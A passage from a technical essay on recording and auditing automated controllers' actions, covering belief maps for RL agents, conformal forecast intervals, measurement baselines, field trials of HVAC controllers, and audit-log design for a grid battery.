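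Their solution is to learn a second estimate alongside the value. This belief map, H, contains the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Whenever the software updates the value Q, it updates H in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + βQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η[1(s, a) + βH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest value in that state, η is the learning rate and β is the discount on later steps. The term 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state and action.

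A short proof shows that the two estimates agree. Multiplying every entry in the map by the reward for that state and action, then adding the results, gives a total that starts at zero, as Q does. Each update changes the total and Q by the same amount, because multiplying 1(s, a) by the rewards gives r, so the two stay equal throughout training. For example, if the map shows an expected 0.3 visits to a state worth −40, that state contributes −12 to the value. The proof requires that the software store both estimates in tables, start them at zero and use rewards that depend only on the state and action.

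Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack player with one trained on a small, fixed set of past experience. The second player's map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, which explained why it stopped drawing cards too early. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good plans, the same ambiguity as in the proof.

The third test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, is the most useful for record-keeping. Forward simulation always produced the same path, while the belief map spread over many possible states. Yau and colleagues think this happened because the agent observed the cart and pole only in coarse steps, which made it much less certain about the future. An action record would need to include the map to show what the value represented, but the simulation might still better predict what the cart would do.

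The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because they start from random weights, although the maps remained informative in the experiments. Yau and colleagues say the method is best suited to small problems. They also warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute a false intention to an agent and to assign blame incorrectly after an accident.

### Adding the time

A belief map adds up expected visits over the whole future. An expected 0.3 visits to "line overloaded" could refer to the next second or an hour from now, so the entry still doesn't show when the controller expected the overload. Ruggeri and colleagues learn a separate total for each horizon and subtract each total from the next. Without discounting, if the expected number of overloads is 0.25 over nine steps and 0.30 over ten, the probability of an overload at the tenth step is 0.05.

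The forecast was tested on a taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. It showed that the taxi's plan changed between 9 and 10 units of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later.

The predictions were accurate on average, with typical errors of about 0.02 or less in the predicted probabilities. Ruggeri and colleagues call them accurate for all actions, but the largest errors were 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.21 to 0.78 for those it rejected. The largest errors matter more here than the average because an investigator usually reads the record of an unusual action, and the forecasts for rejected actions deserve particular caution.

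Towers and colleagues instead retrained game-playing agents to predict each of their next 40 rewards separately. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals, and training ran about 10% slower. In an underwater shooting game, the researchers compared an agent's forecasts for firing and for doing nothing. The agent predicted that firing would bring a reward sooner, but the two forecasts then converged, so firing at that moment had no other expected benefit.

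For a battery, these forecasts would still be in units of reward. The method of Ruggeri and colleagues accepts any outcome that software can compute from the state, including whether the power on a line exceeds 40 MW, which can be checked with a meter.

### What the alternative would have led to

A forecast for the chosen action shows what the controller expected to gain, but a forecast for an alternative is needed to show what it gave up. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, gives the example of a robot crossing an office building. The robot expects its route to take five minutes, involve 0.2 collisions and be somewhat intrusive for the people working there. A more direct route would take four minutes, but with 0.4 expected collisions and much more intrusion. According to the explanation, the minute saved isn't worth the extra collisions and intrusion.

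*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes how software finds such alternatives. The planner minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. To find a faster route, the software gives time very little weight, requires the trip to be shorter by a set amount, and solves the problem again. It does the same for each of the other objectives. The required improvement has to be large enough to notice, because the reader learns nothing about the trade-off from a route that saves two seconds. If no plan can improve on an objective, the software reports that its value is already the best possible.

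They tested the explanations on 99 people. Each participant was told the price of every second of travel, every collision and every intrusion, and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one at those prices. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with the explanations. The regression results imply that when the robot had planned for different priorities, a typical participant's chance of noticing rose from about 44% to 75%. When the priorities matched, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 68% to 89%. The study shows that people can use such forecasts, but it didn't test whether the forecasts were right, because participants took the predicted minutes and collisions as given.

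Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained a reverse world model to predict how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to prefer another action (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, 2025). Showing users these predictions significantly improved their understanding of the agent's policy.

If the battery had operated at its preferred 2 MW, the line would have carried 44 MW. For larger systems, *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) recommends explaining only the states in which the choice of action greatly affects performance. The battery's software could likewise restrict its forecasts of alternatives to cases where a limit changes the battery's output.

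No reading can test the forecast for an action the controller did not take, but that action's outcome can be estimated better once the result of the chosen action is known. *World Models* (2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasts from estimates of what another action would have led to under the conditions that occurred. *Look Back* (2026) reports that models that make the second kind of estimate are easier to learn when the effects of actions are more predictable than the surroundings. This applies to the battery, because its effect on the line is known and the load is uncertain. The later estimate should be recorded in its own entry, leaving the original forecast unchanged.

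### An interval from past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to calculate an interval for any forecast, whatever model produced it. For the battery's 95% interval, the steps are:

1. Collect 999 past forecasts of the line flow that played no part in building the model, and the readings that followed.
2. Calculate the absolute error of each, meaning its size without the plus or minus sign.
3. Sort the errors and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.5 MW.
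4. Add this error to the new forecast and subtract it, which gives 39.5 to 40.5 MW.

The rule in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) is to add one to the number of errors, multiply by the desired probability, and round up. Here that gives 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new, still unknown error together with the 999 old ones. If it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950, and in that case the reading falls inside the interval. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be accurate. A bad model has larger errors and therefore a wider interval.

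Conformal prediction needs exchangeability, meaning the errors would be just as likely in any other order. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains this as the new case having no special status compared with the old ones.

The 95% is also an average over all situations. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) points out that this basic method gives every interval the same width. The battery's intervals could be right 98% of the time in calm conditions and only 38% of the time when a large factory is starting up. If start-ups account for one moment in twenty, the average is still 95%. One remedy in Angelopoulos and Bates is to divide each past error by the model's uncertainty estimate at that moment, then multiply by the current estimate when forming the new interval. The interval then widens during start-ups, provided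 the model's uncertainty estimate is higher at those times.

### Why control strains the guarantee

The battery produces 999 errors in 100 seconds, and they may all come from the same calm spell. Each error also tends to resemble the one before it. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) notes that the exact guarantee therefore doesn't extend to time series.

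Feedback makes this worse because the controller helps create the conditions it has to forecast. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this loop for a policy that keeps learning, where past data shape the policy and the policy determines which data come next. Past errors under version 11 of the battery's software may not predict errors under version 12 well, because version 12 takes the battery into different states.

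Other agents may also change their behaviour when the controller changes. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies this problem and recalculates the interval after each round. For example, if the operators of a neighbouring factory learn that the battery always relieves the line, they may start their machines at busier times, and past errors would no longer be a reliable guide to new ones.

One group of remedies gives some past errors more weight than others. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two versions. If only the mix of situations has changed, the software gives more weight to errors from situations that are now common. If conditions are drifting in an unknown way, it gives more weight to recent errors. The first version requires knowing how much more common each situation has become, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that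 such quantities are difficult to calculate, which has held back practical use.

Another group reacts to mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate that the software aims for after every result:

new target = old target + 0.005 × (0.05 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the reading fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Starting from 5%, a miss lowers the target to 4.525%, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it to 5.025%, which narrows the next interval slightly.

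Their guarantee requires no assumption about the data. With these settings, the actual miss rate over T actions differs from 5% by at most 191/T. For the battery, the difference is at most one percentage point after 19,100 actions, or about 32 minutes. Over the first 100 seconds, the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 24%. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for intervals that were right 90% of the time. They showed results for the four stocks on which fixed intervals clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals stayed near 90% throughout.

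This long-run average is a weaker guarantee than the original one, because a method can meet it and still miss repeatedly during the ten minutes that matter. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) cautions that adaptive methods generally can't guarantee the probability that a controller stays safe. The paper instead estimates the largest change a new policy could cause in the data and widens the intervals to allow for it.

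Other recent methods are designed to adjust faster or more selectively. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the adaptive rule and gives more weight to past cases that resemble the present one, which would help with the factory's start-ups. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several update rules modelled on PID control, the standard feedback method in industry. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction* uses only a window of recent errors and, when conditions change gradually, limits how far the probability can be above or below its target.

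In an action record, naming the method used matters more than which of these methods it is, because "95%" may refer to this action, to an average over similar actions or to an average over the whole day. The entry should therefore include the method, its current target and the period the past errors came from.

### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. About 950 of every 1,000 readings should fall inside their 95% intervals, and 100 trips with 0.2 expected collisions each should produce about 20 collisions. One trip isn't enough to test the collision forecast, nor is one reading outside its 95% interval enough to show that the interval was wrong. If all 1,000 readings fall inside their intervals, the intervals are probably too wide.

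Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. It needs a separate check, because a controller that always predicts a flow between 0 and 100 MW will never be wrong. Software could be perfectly calibrated but useless if it gave an infinitely wide interval 95% of the time and an impossible one the other 5%. The adaptive method also gives an infinitely wide interval whenever its target falls below zero, so the next result can't be a miss. An auditor should count how often this happens.

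Statisticians often combine the two qualities in an interval score, where lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the reading falls outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the reading and the nearest end of the interval. If the reading is 40.8 MW, the battery's interval of 39.5 to 40.5 MW scores 1 + 40 × 0.3 = 13. An interval of 30 to 50 MW would score worse, at 20, even though it contains the reading.

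A forecast's score also depends on how hard the forecast was. The load hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so a program that assumes it won't change at all may predict the next reading almost as well as the battery's model. Engineers can run that program on the same records and compare the scores. The ten-minute forecast of stored energy is a harder test, because it depends on how the load changes and on the battery's later commands.

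## The realised result and how it was measured

The first line reading after the 6 MW command is 40.6 MW, just outside the expected interval of 39.5 to 40.5 MW. A record with a single "success" field would probably show the action as a failure, although the battery followed the command exactly.

### Received, moved, changed, caused

A success field combines four claims: the equipment received the command, it moved, the target quantity changed, and the action caused that change. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a later one can be false even when the earlier ones are true.

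| Fact | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The battery received the command | Inverter's acknowledgement: 6.0 MW | Whether the inverter obeyed |
| The battery moved | Battery meter: from 5.9 to 6.0 MW | Whether the line felt it |
| The line flow changed | Line meter: from 40.1 to 40.6 MW | What changed it |
| The action caused a change | Flow without the battery: 46.6 MW | Whether that estimate is right |

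The flow rose although the battery increased its output. The load meter read 46.6 MW instead of the forecast 46.0 MW, and subtracting the battery's 6.0 MW gives the flow of 40.6 MW. The miss therefore came from the load forecast. Without the battery's own meter, an engineer couldn't rule out that the forecast was correct and the battery had delivered only 5.4 MW.

The target quantity also has to be the one the owner cares about. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) simulated a cooling plant in which warmer chilled water made the chiller about 3% more efficient per degree. But warmer water carries away less heat, so the pumps had to move more of it, and pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. Both rules that raised the water temperature used slightly more energy overall than a fixed setting, although the chiller's meter alone could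 have shown a saving.

### The measurement entry

An error of 0.5% on a reading of 40.6 MW is about 0.2 MW, so the true flow was between 40.4 and 40.8 MW, which is over the line's 40 MW limit across the whole range. The reading also counts as a miss for the forecast, even though 40.4 MW would have been inside the interval, because the software built the interval from past readings with the same kind of meter error.

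| Item | Battery's entry |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Line meter 2, at the substation |
| Calibration | Within 0.5% of the reading; last checked in March |
| Sampling time | Average over 20 milliseconds, ending 90 milliseconds after the command |
| Delay | Arrives 30 milliseconds after sampling |
| Baseline method | Measured load, with the battery at zero |
| Baseline version | v3 |

With this delay, the reading arrives 120 milliseconds after the command, when the controller has already issued the next one. Software that pairs each reading with the latest command would attribute every result to the wrong action. Matching readings to commands by the time each reading was sampled avoids this, provided the clocks agree.

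The entry for each instrument should include its location. In the chiller trials of Luo and colleagues, each chiller had a sensor on its outgoing water, and a master sensor measured the combined supply. At one point, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor. The limit was 45 °F at the master sensor, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F. This was a real improvement if the master sensor was right, but if the chiller's sensor was right, the water was 2 °F warmer than the building's managers intended. Luo and colleagues add that even perfectly calibrated sensors could differ, because they measure the water at slightly different points.

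Some reported savings are estimated without an energy meter. *Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* (2012) describes an earlier test of ceiling heating in which researchers reported savings of 10–20%. They approximated energy use by the difference between the water's set temperature and the outdoor temperature. The entry for such a result should give both temperatures and the formula, so that readers don't mistake the figure for metered energy.

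Averaging more readings reduces random error but not calibration error. If a meter always reads 0.2 MW too high, the average of a million readings is also 0.2 MW too high. The error cancels when an engineer compares two periods measured by the same meter, unless someone recalibrates the meter in between. Luo and colleagues show a chiller sensor whose readings jumped when it was recalibrated. If an engineer compared the weeks before and after the recalibration, the jump would look like an effect of the controller.

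### A baseline for one action

The effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Meters can measure only what happened, so the record needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The calculated effect of the same 6 MW command can vary greatly depending on which baseline the software uses.

| Baseline | Flow without the action | Effect on the line |
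|---|---|---|
| Battery at zero, measured load | 46.6 MW | 6.0 MW less |
| Battery at zero, old load forecast | 46.0 MW | 5.4 MW less |
| Battery kept at 5.9 MW, measured load | 40.7 MW | 0.1 MW less |
| Reading just before the command | 40.1 MW | 0.5 MW more |

The 5.4 MW figure is wrong because it attributes the forecast's error to the battery. The last row is also wrong, because it attributes a rise in load to the battery. The other two figures are correct but measure different effects: 6.0 MW is the effect of having the battery on, and 0.1 MW is the effect of this particular command. An owner who added up the 6.0 MW figure for every command would count the same relief ten times a second.

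Many districts have no separate load meter and calculate the load by adding the battery's output to the line flow. The calculated effect of 46.6 − 40.6 = 6.0 MW is then the same as the battery meter's reading. A separate load meter would provide a real but coarse check. If each meter has an independent error of 0.5%, the difference between load and flow is uncertain by about 0.3 MW, compared with 0.03 MW for the battery meter.

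### Baselines for longer trials

Meter readings alone cannot show how much energy a cooling plant would have used under its old controller. Energy-saving contracts commonly follow the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol, which defines the saving as the energy measured before a change minus the energy measured after it, adjusted for changed conditions. Suppose a plant used 100 MWh last June and 95 MWh this June under a new controller. If the old controller would have needed 108 MWh in this June's hotter weather, the saving is 13 MWh, not 5. The protocol accepts meters on the affected equipment, meters for the whole site, or a simulation calibrated against measurements.

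Demand-response programmes, which pay customers to reduce consumption when the grid is short of power, need a baseline for a single afternoon. A common rule averages the customer's load at the same hour on recent similar days and corrects it using the hours just before the event. If the district's load at 17:20 averaged 45.0 MW over ten working days, and today's load was 1.2 MW above average just before the event, the baseline is 46.2 MW and the battery's effect is 5.6 MW. Anyone can check this calculation, which is useful when money depends on it, but customers can inflate the correction by using more power shortly before an event. The rule also fails if it averages line flow instead of load. If the battery had held the line at 40 MW on all ten evenings, the uncorrected baseline would be 40 MW, and today's discharge would appear to have increased the flow by 0.6 MW.

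A simple before-and-after comparison mixes the controller's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Comparing periods with similar weather and load partly fixes this. Alternating two controllers every day or so is better, because slow changes such as equipment fouling affect both about equally. However, one controller can leave the building warmer or cooler for the next. With a simulated baseline, an engineer can test both controllers in identical weather, but the result depends on the model.

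In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers with 206 tests of heating and cooling controllers in real buildings. They judged that 71% of the papers used test methods that could give unreliable results. Savings measured against simulations were higher on average than those measured against real operation, though there were too few simulation-based results for a statistical test. They suggest this is because a building model's error is often as large as the 10–20% saving being measured, and because researchers tune the model by hand while hoping for an impressive result.

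The results also depended on how long each test ran and how much of the building it covered. The averages below give longer tests more weight.

| Savings | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, commercial buildings | Part of the building: 27% | Whole building: 13% |
| Cost, commercial buildings | Part of the building: 26% | Whole building: 12% |
| Energy, homes | Part of the home: 25% | Whole home: 23% |
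| Cost, homes | Under a week: 57% | A week or longer: 22% |

These figures come from different buildings, so the test method may not account for the whole gap. But some gap is to be expected, because a zone kept cooler than its neighbours draws heat from them. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a building in which a new controller ran only one corner zone during a cold spell. For each degree that the controller lowers the temperature there, the zone loses 45 W less to the outdoors and draws 90 W from the rest of the building. Its own heating therefore falls by 135 W, but heating elsewhere in the building has to supply 90 W of that. Over five days the zone appeared to save $1.83, but the whole building saved only $0.62. If the zone had no outside wall, none of the apparent saving would be real.

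Khabbazi and Kircher correct the error using zone temperatures and the rate at which heat passes through the walls. Their method needs no energy baseline, but it still needs a temperature baseline, which is much easier to supply when the old controller held the zone at a fixed setting.

A short test can overstate a controller's benefit if it ends before stored energy is replaced. A controller that lets a building cool down uses heat stored in its walls, which the old controller has to replace after the test. Similarly, discharging the battery at 6 MW for ten minutes removes 1 MWh. Recharging it means buying that energy back, plus extra to cover losses, and a result that stops at the end of the discharge omits this cost.

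### The chiller-plant trials

The trials that Luo and colleagues published in 2022 illustrate both a careful design and its difficulties. Their learned controller alternated daily with a conventional one from the building-systems company Trane for three months at each site. The analysts discarded the first two hours after each changeover and grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load. They compared the two controllers within each group, then averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it. This gave the 9% saving at the university and the 13% saving at the mixed-use building.

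Alternation gave both controllers similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays. The two-hour gap may have been too short, since Khabbazi and colleagues say that the effects of stored heat can last for several days. This carry-over was probably smaller here than in tests that let room temperatures drift, because both controllers had to maintain comfort. If the learned controller's water settings changed how much cooling the building drew, matching by load would also remove part of the controller's effect along with the effect of the weather.

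The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues regard the changing weather between warm and cool seasons as a reason to expect the controller to work all year. It may well do so, but because the savings depend on the weather, 9% and 13% are averages for the trial months, not annual savings.

The controller also changed throughout the trials. It retrained itself every day on the latest data, and about 5% of its actions were experiments. The engineers fixed software, relaxed constraints that had proved too tight, and several times changed the program that passed its commands to the equipment. In one trial the cumulative saving rose over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, better software or cooler weather could explain the rise, but the trial results can't distinguish between these explanations. They also had no time to test the controller with individual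 parts removed, so the savings can only be attributed to the series of versions as a whole.

Trane had tuned its own controller before the trials, so Luo and colleagues infer that the savings over an average plant would probably be larger. This is reasonable, but some of the extra saving would come from tuning that an owner could buy without a learned controller. In a simulated plant in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, a learned controller arrived at almost the same rule that engineers already use, and beat a well-tuned version of it by only 1.3%. The plants differ, so this result doesn't contradict the trials, but it shows why the record also has to identify the version of the baseline controller.

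*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". They are still far better evidence than a good forecast. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), researchers who predict energy use or workloads accurately rarely measure how much energy their predictions save.

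### Field trials since 2025

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report that a learned controller cut energy use by 14–21% in a working data centre. It also notes that other researchers criticised Google's 2016 claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both kinds of controller on a home's heat pump. During the winter of 2022–23, the researchers alternated ordinary operation with predictive control, obtaining 65 usable days of ordinary operation and 23 of predictive control. They tested the learned controller for 23 days in January and February 2025. Any comparison between the two controllers therefore has to correct for differences between the winters and for anything else that changed in the home over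 two years.

*Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from four predictive-control projects in California. All four responded to invented electricity prices, so the cost savings were calculated and never appeared on a bill.

| Site | Load cut in six expensive hours | Cost saving on the controlled equipment |
|---|---|---|
| House | 50–80% | 50–70% |
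| Six small commercial buildings | About 30% | About 10% |
| Large office building | 40–65% | 50–60% |
| University campus | About 80% | About 10% |

The abstract reports cost reductions of up to 80%, but the largest in the results is 70%. The 80% is a reduction in load during the expensive hours. The two can differ widely, as on the campus, where the controller met the evening's demand from a tank of two million gallons of chilled water that the chillers had to refill at another time. The controller was compared with staff who ran the chillers by hand and used the tank cautiously, so a simple timetable might also have achieved some of the gain.

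### Why a single effect is often unmeasurable

Suppose version 12 of the battery's software should lower the average line flow by 0.1 MW compared with version 11, while unrelated changes in load make individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 1 MW. With n independent readings for each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two averages is

1.96 × 1 MW × √(2/n)

A margin of 0.1 MW requires about 770 readings for each version. Even then, a real effect of 0.1 MW would be statistically significant only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,570 readings for each version. A single reading before and after a change has a margin of 2.8 MW, 28 times the effect.

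The battery could collect 770 readings in 77 seconds, but they wouldn't be independent, because the load hardly changes from one reading to the next. When the correlation between successive readings is 0.99 and fades steadily with time, 199 readings contain about as much information about the average as one independent reading. Each version then needs about 153,000 readings, or just over four hours of operation. At a correlation of 0.999, it needs almost two days.

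An engineer who switched versions at every step could detect the effect with far fewer readings, because this correlation means that neighbouring readings share most of their noise. At a correlation of 0.99, the difference between two neighbouring readings has a standard deviation of only 0.14 MW. This works only if the full effect appears within one step and disappears as quickly. A battery affects a line that quickly, but a chilled-water plant takes far longer to respond.

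The chiller trials ran each controller for about 45 days at each site, or slightly fewer where the trial paused in August. Each day produced hundreds of five-minute readings, but these were correlated because they shared the same weather and building use, so the number of days is a better guide to precision than the number of readings. If energy use still varied by 10% from day to day after the matching, the margin of error on a 9% saving would be about four percentage points. Luo and colleagues give no margin of error. This is normal in the field, as Khabbazi and colleagues found confidence intervals in only 9% of papers.

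Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, had already proposed ways to test whether a difference between controllers is statistically significant when weather and occupancy keep changing. Such methods can't make up for imprecise data. *Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* notes that comparing direct metering with a statistical baseline can reliably detect only large differences.

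For most single actions in a building, the accurate entry for the effect is therefore "not measurable", with a reference to the trial that measured the controller's average effect. The record can still show that the equipment received the command and moved. The battery is an exception because a meter reads its output directly and the physics connecting that output to the line flow is simple.

### Explaining a mismatch

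When a result differs from the expectation, software can search for the assumption that was wrong. Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, presented a method for this at the DATE conference on electronic design. It works in four steps:

1. Engineers write one model of how the equipment should look from outside and a more detailed model of how it works inside. Each model is a set of states with rules for moving between them.
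2. They add assumptions about the commands, the surroundings and the equipment's condition, and require both models to end in the same state.
3. A solver checks whether all these statements can be true together. If they can, there is nothing to explain.
4. If they can't, the solver returns a group of statements that conflict. The software removes the equipment's assumption with the highest weight and checks again, until the conflict is gone. The removed assumptions are the explanation.

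In one example, a wind park orders a turbine into normal operation, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead. Once the software removes the assumption that the wind exceeds 100 metres per second, the two models can be consistent, so the explanation is strong wind. In another example, a traffic controller tells a vehicle to proceed, but the vehicle brakes because it has detected a pedestrian.

For the battery, the statements would be that the load is 46.0 MW, the battery delivers 6.0 MW, the meter is accurate to 0.2 MW, and the meter reads 40.6 MW. They can't all be true, because the first two imply a flow of 40.0 MW, which would give a reading of at most 40.2 MW. Removing any one of the load forecast, the assumption about the battery's output, or the assumption about the meter's accuracy resolves the conflict. If the engineer enters the readings from the battery and load meters as fixed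 facts, only the load forecast has to be removed.

The weights matter when no such reading exists. In the traffic example, the conflicting group contains both the sighting of the pedestrian and the rule that a vehicle must stop for pedestrians. Removing either would end the conflict, and the explanation cites the pedestrian because the software ranks the sighting first. The method can't find a cause that nobody wrote down. If a second factory had connected to the line downstream of the load meter, the software could only have picked one of the assumptions on its list as the cause.

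Alkhiyami and colleagues report correct explanations in every case, but they built the models and planted the conflicts themselves. The published group of conflicting statements in the wind-turbine example also has a gap. It includes the rule about adjusting the blades but not the wind speed, which the software then removes.

The solver took 0.22 seconds for a turbine model with 10 internal states and 71.5 seconds for one with 31. For traffic models, it took 0.07 seconds with one vehicle and 0.60 with ten. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider solving during operation infeasible and plan to store explanations for expected problems in advance. Explanations for an action record can be computed later, but the total computing time still matters. If 5% of the battery's readings fall outside their 95% intervals, it has 43,200 mismatches a day. Explaining them all would take under three hours of computing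 at 0.22 seconds each, or almost 36 days at 71.5 seconds each. One factory start-up can cause hundreds of mismatches in a row, so the software could explain the first and link the others to it.

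## Writing and protecting records at machine speed

The battery's controller has a tenth of a second to store the record of each action, and the record then has to survive crashes, full disks and tampering by people with a reason to do it.

### One record from controller to archive

A disk usually finishes a small write within a few milliseconds, but occasionally takes much longer. A controller that waited for the disk would sometimes send its command late. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* lists reduced performance as a drawback of keeping an audit trail. Engineers therefore keep storage outside the control path, the chain of steps between measurement and command. The controller takes microseconds to copy each record into a reserved area of memory, and a separate program then moves it to disk.

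| Time from the command | Step for the 6 MW record |
|---|---|
| 3 ms before | The controller writes the inputs, reason, permitting limit and expected outcome to memory, with a sequence number and the time |
| 0 ms | The controller sends the command |
| A few milliseconds after | The storage program copies the entry to disk |
| 100 ms after | The controller sends the next command, under the next number |
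| 120 ms after | The line reading arrives, and the storage program adds a result entry with the original number |
| Within a minute | The storage program seals the entries and sends the seal to someone outside the company |
| Within an hour | The storage program copies the entries to an archive at another site |

The result goes into a new entry because software that can edit the original entry could also change the forecast to fit the result. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* proposes a similar division for software agents, with separate entries before an action, after it and when it fails. If the machine crashes during an action, the first entry has no matching result, so an investigator knows where to look. The paper's sample code for logging a failure fills in the action's name and the error but leaves the time and session at default values, so it may be hard to tell which attempt failed.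 Giving all entries for an attempt the same sequence number avoids this problem.

Some results arrive much later than the line reading. If every record also contains a forecast of stored energy ten minutes ahead, 6,000 records still lack their result at any moment.

Ordinary memory loses its contents when the power fails, which is when a grid battery's records matter most. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, S&P Global reported that the Spanish grid operator had not yet published its full final data because measuring equipment had failed along with the power. A recorder needs its own power supply that lasts long enough to write everything in memory to disk.

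### When logging fails

If the disk fills up or the storage program crashes, the controller can continue without records, hand over to a simpler controller, or stop. The choice depends on what stopping would do. If the battery stops, the line is overloaded by 6 MW. A trading firm can stop sending orders at little risk, although it still holds what it has already bought. A surgical tool that stops mid-movement may do more harm than one that finishes the movement unrecorded.

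Holding records in memory gives people time to repair the fault. One gigabyte holds a million records of 1 kB each, which is almost 28 hours of the battery's actions but less than 17 minutes for a controller that acts 1,000 times a second. The battery's controller could therefore keep running at first and alert the shift operator. If the memory is nearly full, the controller could hand over to a fallback that follows a fixed rule, such as delivering the load minus 40 MW within the battery's limits. The fallback needs far fewer records because anyone could later recompute its commands from the grid company's meter readings and the battery's charge.

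Published designs for software agents differ on whether a missing record should block an action. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's permission immediately before each action. The gate executes the action if the agent has permission, denies it if the agent doesn't, and halts if the information needed to decide is missing or too uncertain. In one example, it denies a payment above the transaction limit but halts a payment with an unreliable risk indicator until better data arrive. The component that writes the audit record does not influence the decision, so a broken log would not by itself stop a payment. In Chang and Chang's record format, by contrast, a missing record never counts as approval. Their rule suits an agent that sends money or deletes files, because a delay usually does little harm, but it would be dangerous for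 a battery that is keeping a line within its limit.

The controller should keep numbering its actions while the log is down. The first entry after the repair can then include the last number saved, the number of records lost and the cause. The alarm for a logging failure should also go to someone other than the operator. Otherwise, the operator could switch off the log before a questionable action and claim the log had failed.

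### How much to keep

| | Battery, 10 actions a second | Controller with 1,000 actions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Records per day | 864,000 | 86.4 million |
| Data per second | 10 kB | 1 MB |
| Data per day | 864 MB | 86.4 GB |
| Data per year | 315 GB | 31.5 TB |

These figures assume 1 kB per record. One ordinary disk can hold years of the battery's records, so the battery's owner has little reason to discard any. The faster controller would fill a 20 TB disk in under eight months.

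Compression reduces the volume without losing data, because most of each record repeats the previous one. The inverter's rating, the software version and the names of the limits rarely change. If only 60 of the 1,000 bytes differ between records, storing one full record a minute and only the differences in between reduces the battery's daily total from 864 MB to about 53 MB. However, one damaged entry can make the rest of that minute's records unreadable.

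Some plant databases save space by storing a reading only when it has changed by a set amount. These readings are fine for a trend chart, but replaying a controller's decision from them can give a different action from the one it took. Suppose the database ignores changes of less than 0.2 MW, the last stored load is 46.0 MW and the true load is 46.15 MW. The controller correctly sends 6.15 MW, but recomputing the action from the stored load gives 6.0 MW, and an auditor may suspect a software fault.

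Another way to save space is a rolling buffer, which holds the most recent period in full detail and overwrites the oldest part. When a trigger fires, the software saves the buffer and keeps recording for a while, so the saved file covers the time before and after the event. Ten minutes of the battery's records take only 6 MB. The triggers are hard to choose. Saving the buffer whenever a reading fell outside its 95% interval would mean about 43,200 saves a day and discard almost nothing, while saving it only for overloads would lose the records of other problems that nobody expected.

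Fernandez proposes that systems that act too fast to store everything may keep only a sample of routine records. The software must still log every halt with its reason, capture every change between executing and halting, and keep a sample sufficient to reconstruct the basis of the agent's authority at any given moment. If the battery halts 20 times a day for five seconds each time, and the software keeps one routine record in a hundred, it stores about 9,700 records a day, or 9.7 MB.

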